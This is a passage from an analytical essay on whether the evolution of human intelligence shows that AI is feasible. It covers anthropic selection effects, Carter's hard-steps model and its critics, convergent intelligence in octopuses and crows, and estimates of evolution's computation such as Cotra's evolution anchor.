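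Full Indexical Conditioning also asks how likely a random draw from all observers would be to pick Alice. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is about εM and the chance of drawing her is 1/M. Multiplied together, these give ε, however large M is. The number of observers has dropped out, and all that matters is whether there are any. The evidence from Alice's existence is therefore proportional to

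1 − (1 − q)^N,

the probability that at least one site produces observers. This is close to 1 when q is well above 1/N and close to zero when q is well below it. Our existence shows only that q is probably not much smaller than 1/N.

Whether that rules out Hard Intelligence depends on how large the universe is. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses an estimate of about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets in the observable universe. If those were the only rocky planets, then under Hard Intelligence the chance that anyone exists would be less than 1 in 10^979, even if every planet had life. Our existence would then be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. But astronomical observations suggest that the whole universe is very large or infinite. If it has far more than 10^1000 living planets, observers are almost certain to exist somewhere under both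 scenarios, and our existence favours neither.

Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. For example, if Alice wants to know what proportion of British people are Welsh, her class must include everyone in Britain. If she includes only herself, the rule reduces to Neal's.

This condition causes trouble when the question is how often animals evolve human-level intelligence. The reference class should then arguably include every conscious animal, and being human supports each hypothesis in proportion to the share of conscious creatures that have human-level intelligence under it. If conscious animals are common on living planets, that share is roughly 10^1000 times smaller under Hard Intelligence, so the rule favours Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does. Anyone who wants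 to treat our existence as neutral evidence needs a reason to exclude other animals. They could say that creatures unable to ask the question don't belong in the sample, but that is also a choice of reference class.

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) argues that reason never dictates how to assign probabilities to beliefs that are purely about who or where one is, and that such probabilities simply encode a person's practical goals. If so, a person can rationally reject the factor of 10^1000 but can't insist that SSA's neutrality is correct.

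Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that anthropic reasoning applies to any set of things, not just observers, when it is uncertain how one of them was selected. Brewer and colleagues similarly point out that one could use their method to learn about rocks from a single rock. This makes the subject less mysterious but doesn't resolve the disagreement about evolution, because we still have to decide what the sample was drawn from and whether a larger population made it more likely that we would be in the sample.

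### Our late arrival and the empty sky

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds with many observers in our situation, which aren't necessarily the worlds with the most civilisations. Our situation includes having appeared about 4.5 billion years after our planet formed. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom say that SIA might therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so on many living planets but not all of them.

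We also see no sign of intelligent aliens. If civilisations were common and often spread between the stars, one of them might have colonised Earth before people evolved, or become visible from here. Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. An early filter prevents most planets from producing a civilisation. A late filter prevents most civilisations from spreading, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or they destroy themselves first.

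An early filter counts against premise 2′, while a late one is compatible with intelligence evolving easily. SIA favours a late filter because a late filter leaves many more civilisations at our stage. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even someone who initially gives late-filter explanations only a 0.1% chance will end up strongly preferring them to the view that intelligence is extremely rare. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) similarly argues that, because SIA favours a crowded universe and the sky looks empty, believers in SIA need something that suppresses observers. It counts this as tacit support for its own hypothesis of destructive cosmic "infections", but acknowledges that astronomers have searched only a small volume of space.

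Katja Grace, who has studied how SIA and the Great Filter interact, concluded that if the filter is late, it probably lies ahead of us. She also argued that the empty sky is evidence against very powerful AI, because such an AI could probably overcome the obstacles to interstellar travel. SIA could therefore support human-level AI while counting against AI powerful enough to spread between the stars.

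*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that SIA also favours an infinite universe. Such a universe has infinitely many people whether the filter is early or late, so SIA need not predict a late one. But this reply also weakens SIA's support for premise 2′, because an infinite universe would have infinitely many civilisations even if only 1 in 10^1000 living planets produced one. To recover the factor of 10^1000, a defender of SIA has to compare the density of observers instead of their number, and that comparison again favours a late filter.

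The Center on Long-Term Risk model quantifies some of these effects by simulating civilisations that arise at different times, some of which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the regions they control. It then takes into account when people appeared, how long Earth will stay habitable and the fact that we see no expanding civilisations. Under SIA, we should be almost certain that many expanding civilisations will arise in the part of the universe we could still affect. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilisations that have not yet expanded, we should be about 85% confident that none will. The SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around stars that live longer than the Sun can support advanced life.

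Even the crowded worlds in this model are far from Non-hard Intelligence. Out of a million simulated worlds, the one that best explains our observations under both rules has about 7,000 expanding civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe. These are 2.5% of all civilisations like ours, so there are roughly 280,000 in total. The same volume has about 10^19 rocky planets around stars broadly like the Sun. If 0.3% of these are habitable, as in that simulated world, about one habitable planet in 100 billion produces a civilisation. This is partly because expanding civilisations reach some planets before intelligence can evolve there, but life in that world is also "relatively hard", according to the model's description.

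The result depends on the assumption that at least 1% of civilisations expand. Without that minimum, SIA would give more weight to worlds where almost none expand and where intelligence could be much more common. In this model, SIA effectively divides the probability of each possible expansion rate by the rate, so the probability of a world where 1% of civilisations expand rises a hundredfold relative to that of a world where they all do.

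### Simulated observers

The analysis so far assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real, but Bostrom's simulation argument suggests it might not be. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more simulated people with our experiences than evolution ever produced. Under SIA, a small initial probability that we are simulated can then become near certainty.

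Shulman and Bostrom point out that this changes which worlds SIA favours. The number of simulated people depends on how much of the universe's matter and energy advanced civilisations control. If civilisations can spread, a few in each galaxy could eventually use most of its resources. More frequent evolution of intelligence would then add hardly any observers, so SIA would barely favour one civilisation per solar system over a few per galaxy. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a few civilisations means one for every few tens of billions of stars. Under SIA, we should still reject Hard Intelligence, but evolution's success on Earth could be very unusual.

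The simulation argument also supports the feasibility of AI more directly, because advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with large populations. This support does not depend on the history of life.

### From lucky planets to the cost of a search

If intelligence evolved on one planet in 100 billion, it would be easy to evolve compared with what Hard Intelligence claims, but producing it could still be a serious problem for engineers. If they searched as evolution did, they would need to do about 100 billion times as much searching as took place on Earth.

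*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion of using evolution's computation to estimate how much AI would need, considers whether selection effects make such estimates worthless. One commenter points out that a single long search can take much less computation than many short ones, and the person who began the discussion works out how much less. If intelligence requires n improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all in a short time T grows roughly as T^n. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2^n, because a longer search keeps the progress it has already made.

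The calculation starts with a chance of 1 in 10^20 that a planet produces an expanding civilisation in about 10 billion years. This figure assumes that such civilisations originate about a billion light years apart, as Hanson estimates, and that the volume of space for each contains about 10^20 planets. With ten improbable steps, a search 100 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20, to roughly even. The selection effect would then have hidden a factor of only 100 in the length of search needed. With two steps the hidden factor is 10^10, and with one step it is the full 10^20.

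The same approximation gives these rough factors for other success rates:

| Evolution's success rate per planet | One improbable step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^11 | 10^11 | 300,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1000 | 10^500 | 10^100 |

For a given success rate, the correction shrinks as the number of improbable steps grows, because each step is then less improbable, but in Hard Intelligence it is hopelessly large even with ten steps. The person who made the calculation had pointed out earlier in the discussion that in an infinite universe, evolution's success rate could be arbitrarily low and someone would still be there to wonder about it. The figure of 1 in 10^20 avoids this problem only by assuming that expanding civilisations arise about a billion light years apart. The Center on Long-Term Risk found, under SSA, that we are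 probably alone in the part of the universe we could still affect, which makes that spacing doubtful.

It also matters where the improbable steps came in the history of life. If the improbable step was the origin of the first cell, engineers can ignore it, because they already have computers and don't need to create life. If it was a feature of early nervous systems that later allowed brains to become more intelligent, engineers may have to find an equivalent.

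## What does the evolutionary record say about how hard it was?

Some animals outside our own ancestry evolved considerable intelligence, and fossils give rough dates for the main steps that led to us. Both facts bear on premise 2′. They matter most to people who treat our existence as neutral evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, as SSA does when the reference class is evolved intelligent beings. People who accept SIA have less need of them, because under SIA our existence nearly settles the question.

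### Clever animals that are not our ancestors

The observation selection effect covers only what our own ancestors needed. Nothing guarantees that a civilisation will find clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life. If complex learning were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to see it in our own line and nowhere else. In fact there are several cases of convergent evolution:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
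|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, passing the mirror test |

Octopuses are the most informative case because our last common ancestor with them, from which earthworms also descend, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. Among birds, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

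A second case is strong evidence against extreme difficulty. Suppose getting from the worm to an octopus's abilities takes a single step with an average wait of 560 billion years. The chance of that step happening again, outside our line, within 560 million years would be about one in a thousand. If the average wait were a thousand times longer, the chance would be one in a million.

### What octopuses and crows leave open

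Shulman sees three ways to interpret the evidence from these animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. It may instead require a hard step beyond the level of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees. Or their common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a kind of brain that evolution could easily extend in its descendants.

Eyes show how an ancestor could pass on that kind of luck. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of early neurons could similarly have made both octopus and human brains possible. If that feature arose by a freak accident, the later cases of convergence would all depend on that accident.

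In *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022), the astronomer Charles Lineweaver raises this objection to arguments from convergence in general. Eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly, but only among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei. He infers that eukaryotes share deep adaptations that made these traits possible, so how often the traits evolved on Earth is little evidence about planets without eukaryotes. This is a serious problem for estimating how common aliens are, but a smaller one for engineers, who need to worry about shared luck only if it produced something they must recreate.

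The animals' abilities could also come from designs that do not scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare such designs to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to anything else. An octopus is far more versatile than a chess program, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether a larger brain of the same design could learn mathematics.

The fact that no other species has reached the human level is only weak evidence that the last stretch is hard. Humans have caused mass extinctions and are now the dominant tool-users, so they may have prevented a second species from reaching that level. An earlier species at our level would probably have done the same to our ancestors. Anyone who asks how hard the last stretch is will therefore usually belong to the first species on their planet to complete it, whether it is easy or hard. The time that the first species took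 to appear is better evidence.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's whole lifetime. This is odd, because the Sun's lifetime depends on its supply of hydrogen and the pace of evolution depends on biology. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) revisits the argument using newer estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable.

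Carter thought that biologists had no way to calculate how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligence on a planet that stayed habitable forever, so the answer could lie anywhere in an enormous range. If the average were far shorter than the period for which a planet is actually habitable, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it were about the same length, that would be a coincidence. If it were far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would have to do so before they became uninhabitable. Their inhabitants would then see roughly what we see, which is that intelligence took a time comparable to the habitable period to appear. Carter therefore concluded that the average is probably far longer and that intelligent life is rare.

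The argument works only if the time intelligence takes to evolve could have fallen anywhere in an enormous range. If there is a good biological reason to expect it to take a few billion years, there is no coincidence to explain. The argument also depends on nothing having held evolution back until late in Earth's history.

Carter then asked how many of the steps towards intelligence were hard, meaning that their average wait exceeds the time available. His example is throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which takes 42 throws on average. This is easy if you have hundreds of throws and hard if you have a dozen, which is enough only about 24% of the time.

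### Five locks in an hour

The step that took longest was not necessarily the hardest, as Hanson (1998) shows with an example in *The Great Filter*.

You have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers on each, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before it. You will open all five in time on only about one attempt in ten thousand. These are the average times on the successful attempts:

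| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time on successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but successful attempts take the same time on both. Successful attempts on a lock that takes a million years on average would take much the same time too. Someone who heard only about successes could therefore tell the easy locks from the hard ones but could not rank the hard ones.

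The time left over is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. If Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, the hard steps should have happened roughly a billion years apart, though the gaps could vary widely.

### Counting the hard steps

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each step, once possible, has its own constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. Because the steps are hard, every λ is tiny compared with 1/T, where T is the length of the whole habitable period.

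The chance that the steps happen at n particular moments is then nearly the same wherever those moments fall, so long as they are in the right order. To find the chance of finishing by time t, we add up all the possible sets of moments before t. Choosing n moments freely gives a total of t^n, and only one ordering in n! is the right one (n! is 1 × 2 × … × n). The chance is therefore about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n / n!

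The chance of finishing by T is the same expression with T in place of t. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a planet had finished by t, given that it finished by T:

(t/T)^n

The λs cancel, so the dates are some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may be habitable for 5.6 billion years in total. With seven hard steps, the chance that a successful planet completes them as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 21.6%.

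| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth | Average time left over (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 14 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 |

Seven hard steps would not be very surprising, but a hundred are practically ruled out. Four steps best fit the remaining 1.1 billion years. Carter originally proposed only one or two because he thought Earth had about five billion years left. In 2007 he preferred five or six, partly because the fossil record shows major changes at intervals of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. His candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

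This limit helps the evolutionary argument. In the most worrying version of Hard Intelligence, brains improved through hundreds or thousands of separate accidents, each extremely improbable, and we see an orderly progression only because we live on a planet where they all happened. On such a planet, intelligence should have evolved just before the planet became uninhabitable. On Earth it appears to have evolved a billion years before that point, so ordinary selection probably produced most of the improvement, between a handful of lucky steps.

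### The last six million years

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If intelligence has seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other six are equally likely to fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of those six happened since the split is about 0.8%. So one hard step could easily have happened since then, but a second is very unlikely.

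The same calculation gives about 9% for the last 70 million years, roughly the age of the primates, and 55% for the last 560 million years, when our line separated from the octopus's. Timing is therefore strong evidence about the most recent part of our evolution but almost none about the long period since that split, for which convergent evolution is more useful.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that human intelligence has an easy part, which selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by sheer luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. In this account, selection then quickly adapted the easy part to work with the hard one. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds, which suggests an earlier step. The dates allow the single hard step proposed, but they cannot settle the question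 because they are equally compatible with no hard step since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

The argument from timing also has a gap, because it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the next one as likely to succeed as before. Hanson distinguishes steps that can be retried in this way from those that get only one chance, such as the formation of the right kind of solar system. Brains could have had something close to one chance if the first workable design spread everywhere and left no room for others.

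Suppose a brain design with no potential for high intelligence evolves after 10 million years on average and then shuts out all rivals. A design with potential would take 10 billion years on average. The better design evolves first on only about one planet in a thousand. But on those planets it appears after about 10 million years, because if it had taken much longer, the poor design would have evolved first. The fossil record there would show a quick and apparently easy step.

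*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues that a critical step can happen sooner when it competes with a faster route to a dead end. Its example is the genetic code, since simpler codes may have been easier to reach but worse at supporting complex life. We can only speculate about whether anything similar happened with nervous systems, and the dates would not reveal it if it had.

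### Is intelligent life rare?

Carter and Hanson assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with a fixed list of steps and uses the dates when they occurred to estimate how long each would take on average. Its longest list consists of the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence.

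To assume little about the average waits, they gave each power of ten between about five minutes and 10^19 years the same initial probability. They then compared the dates with what each combination of waits predicts, counting only planets where every step happened in time. Very short waits fit badly, because the steps on Earth took hundreds of millions of years. Very long waits fit as well as moderately long ones, for the same reason that we can't tell from a successful lock-picker's times which of the hard locks was harder.

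The table gives the probability that the chance of completing all the steps on a planet like Earth is above 1%, or above one in a trillion:

| Steps included | Above 1%, before the dates | Above 1%, after the dates | Above 1 in a trillion, after the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

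They conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe. They accept that SIA would overturn this conclusion. A second independent origin of one of the steps would also overturn it, at least for that step. For example, they do not count multicellular life as improbable, because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

In the four-step model, the dates cut the probability of an easy history from 18% to 0.03%. But the estimated difficulty of the steps depends mostly on the longest average wait that the model allows. If no step could take more than 10 billion years on average, even the four-step model would give a 50% probability that the chance of success is above 1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this limit unreasonably low. They argue that a transition might require a specific combination of many parts that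 are useless separately, and that each added part would then double the wait.

The model assumes that partial success at a step brings no advantage. That is a reasonable worry for the origin of life, because there was no natural selection before life to reward partial success. It is much more contentious for intelligence. They mention the possibility that language needed a particular set of genetic variants that gave no advantage separately, but also the rival view that selection built language gradually, as it built the eye. If the gradual view is right, there is no reason to allow waits of 10^19 years for that step. The model cannot be used to decide between the two views, because its assumptions already include an answer.

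In Inference, Lineweaver objects mainly that the calculation covers only our own route to intelligence. Life elsewhere might never go through anything like eukaryotes or sex, and he compares the exercise to using the history of English vowels to predict how languages will change on other planets. Carl Sagan argued more optimistically in the 1990s that many individually unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, a typical civilisation would have arisen by one of them, and we should expect to be typical. This is a fair answer to Sagan but not to Lineweaver, who thinks that human-like intelligence is a peculiarity of one species and that we have no reason to expect it anywhere else.

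### Are there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates, which are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People suspect that these were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

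An event may look unique because evidence of other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae get their energy from structures descended from a bacterium that an ancient cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not recognise them as a second case.

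The other explanation is that the first lineage to succeed prevented others from doing so. The first oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted any others that were still evolving the ability. They also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done something similar to other hominins, though researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

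This leaves Carter's question of why we arrived so late. They answer that Earth was not fit for us until recently. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Open fires need about 88%. Eukaryotes and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less.

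Carter had considered this objection in 2007 and replied that living things produced the oxygen, so the delay may be the result of a hard biological step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence could evolve only after oxygen had risen. Short waits became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still went to histories with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. They also ask why so many separate steps should each have taken so long.

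Mills and colleagues answer that the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, as some models of Earth's chemistry suggest. They acknowledge that if oxygen's rise was not just a matter of time, geological hard steps would remain. They say they have offered an alternative to Carter's model that astronomers can test, not a refutation. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

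Under their alternative, humans would no longer look late. If the period fit for humans began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion, we arrived a little over a quarter of the way through it. The formula (t/T)^n then gives a 27% chance of arriving so early with one hard step inside that period, 7% with two and 2% with three. This makes it hard to fit more than one or two hard steps into the whole time since oxygen rose. The formula limits only the number of hard steps, so a single step could still have been very hard.

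### Which steps matter to engineers

Most of the dispute between these researchers is irrelevant to building AI. Only one of the four steps in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' longest list, language and intelligence, is something engineers have to reproduce, and only one of Mills and colleagues' five candidates, *Homo sapiens*, is about thinking.

This changes how to use the formula E / (p × a), in which p is the fraction of planets where evolution succeeds. Suppose p is 10^-24 because there are four equally hard steps, each with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the time available. Engineers who searched as evolution did could ignore the first three steps, but would need about a million times as much search as Earth devoted to the last. They would need no extra search if the origin of life accounts for all the improbability, and 10^24 times as much if intelligence does. The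 dates fit all three cases equally well, because they do not show which step was hardest.

Neither list includes early nervous systems, though they are the early stage most likely to matter. Shulman points out that engineers can at least study and dissect living animals. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, so if neurons rely on some feature that evolution found by luck, it must be subtle.

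A dead end in brain design would be a bigger problem, because our ancestors could have avoided it by luck and left no sign of it in the record. In the example with odds of one in a thousand, engineers with no better method than evolution's would have to develop about a thousand brain designs to find one with potential, though they could at least discard the poor ones.

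## How much computation did evolution use, and do engineers need as much?

Someone with no idea how to design a mind could still try to repeat the evolutionary search that produced one. Shulman and Bostrom call the argument based on this idea the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps premise 2′ but replaces 3′ with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant natural selection in our past within a human timescale. The computers would run a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, copies them with random changes, and lets the best-scoring ones produce the next generation.

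### From neurons to operations

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate of evolution's computation with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, which leaves out most of the history of life. Much of evolution's selection may have gone into the chemistry that gives cells their energy, but engineers don't need to reinvent that chemistry because computers run on electricity. Eric Baum thinks the estimate leaves out something useful, because the way genomes are organised is older than neurons and may have made later searches easier.

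They count neurons rather than animals because testing candidates is the main cost, and to test a brain, the program has to let it develop, learn and act. The estimate goes as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
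2. Other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, might raise the total to 10^25. Humans hardly affect it. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.
3. Each neuron costs a certain number of operations per second to simulate, depending on how much detail the simulation includes.
4. To fit a billion years into one, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did.

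The table applies these steps to the neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom mention. The last column is the rate multiplied by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
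| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top of that range matches the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their own inputs imply. At 10^31 FLOPS, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron for every 17 minutes of simulated life, while their least computationally demanding model requires about one per simulated second.

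The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would add about fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which almost exactly reaches the published low end but falls short of the corrected one by a factor of a thousand. They thought more hardware or a longer run could add only a few more orders of magnitude.

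### How much could engineers save?

Besides avoiding evolution's wasted mutations and irrelevant selection, an engineer could use less computation to test candidates. For example, replacing a year of simulated life with an hour-long test would cut the computation almost 9,000-fold. Shulman and Bostrom note that AI programs already develop in very simple worlds, such as games and mathematical proofs.

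They could not find a basis for estimating the total savings, which they wrote might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The argument depends on which figure is right. With very simple neurons, a rerun of evolution would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP before any savings. Saving five orders of magnitude would reduce that to 3 × 10^39, which is still infeasible. Saving twenty-five would reduce it to 3 × 10^19, which a single modern AI chip could do in less than a day. Nobody has evolved a mind on one chip, so savings that large are evidently not easy to get, though they may be possible.

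Shulman and Bostrom say the argument might require reducing the computation needed to rerun evolution by as much as thirty orders of magnitude, and by more if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, because a reliable rerun would then have to simulate many planets.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds, and about 10^21 animals were alive at any given time. The average animal did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she put at 10^4 FLOPS. Multiplying these three numbers gives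 10^41 FLOP.

Treating our average ancestor as a worm is more reasonable than it may seem. By Cotra's figures, today's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOPS, slightly more than seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOPS each. Also, humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now.

Cotra's total is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's figure for very simple neurons. If her animals have 302 neurons each, as the best-studied nematode does, her estimate includes about thirty times fewer neurons than theirs and allows about thirty times less computation for each one. It also covers about a third as much time. Neither estimate is precise enough to make this a serious disagreement.

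The evolution anchor was one of six that she used to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises them as follows:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
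| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. Combining these weights with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, she put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. The evolution anchor had little effect on that date. It mattered more to people who wanted an upper limit on the computation needed, including Sempere, who accepts that using as much computation as evolution did would give a good chance of producing human-level intelligence.

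### What the count leaves out

Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, because what a brain does depends on what it senses. Similarly, a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

The extra computation could be trivial or enormous. Sempere estimates that the computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS. Running one copy for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 10^41 FLOP for the worms' brains. But 10^21 animals would not fit into one copy. If each needed its own world, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation as the brains, bringing the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

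Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects other criticisms and, where possible, their effect on the total. One blogger estimates that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Jennifer Lin argues that a rerun of evolution would also need simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, and as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored. On one estimate, correcting for the possibility that Earth was lucky could add up to six orders of magnitude.

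Ahuja and Schmidt instead tried to set a ceiling by converting the sunlight that reaches Earth into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. They got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. These numbers are hard to reproduce. Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOPS on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^47 FLOP, millions of times higher than theirs. Very little sunlight powers nervous systems, so a much lower figure could be right, but it would be an estimate of the energy brains used rather than a strict limit.

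They also spent some time trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up, partly because the exercise defeats the purpose of the anchor. A count of the computation evolution actually used is at least tied to history, while the computation needed for a smaller artificial world depends on someone's guess about what would be enough.

Counting all living things gives a much larger total than counting brains. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, cites Matt Mahoney's estimate of about 10^50 operations, which includes copying DNA and building proteins. Most of that work has nothing to do with intelligence. Yampolskiy also quotes Livnat and Papadimitriou, who note that life has gone through only about 10^12 generations. A phone can perform more steps than that in an hour. Nearly all of evolution's computation therefore comes from the number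 of animals alive at once and the computation each did during its life, rather than from the number of generations.

### Is evolution's total relevant?

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that figures like these are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. In one of the essay's imagined conversations, set in about 2006, someone calculates that evolution used 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off.

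Yudkowsky replies that he expects computers and brains to use computation as differently as they use energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when AI will arrive. The amount of computation AI needs also falls over time as its designers learn more.

He adds that anyone could have seen in advance that 10^43 was too high. In his view, rerunning evolution was an "insanely costly" method that appealed mainly because it required no understanding of minds, and researchers were bound to find one that needed less computation.

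Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report was meant to give rough limits. He argued that if one route to transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody will plausibly have built such an AI by then, by that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and objected that a method gives an upper limit only if it works. He doubted that the method Cotra relied on would work, and he expected the design behind OpenAI's GPT models to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for reaching transformative AI.

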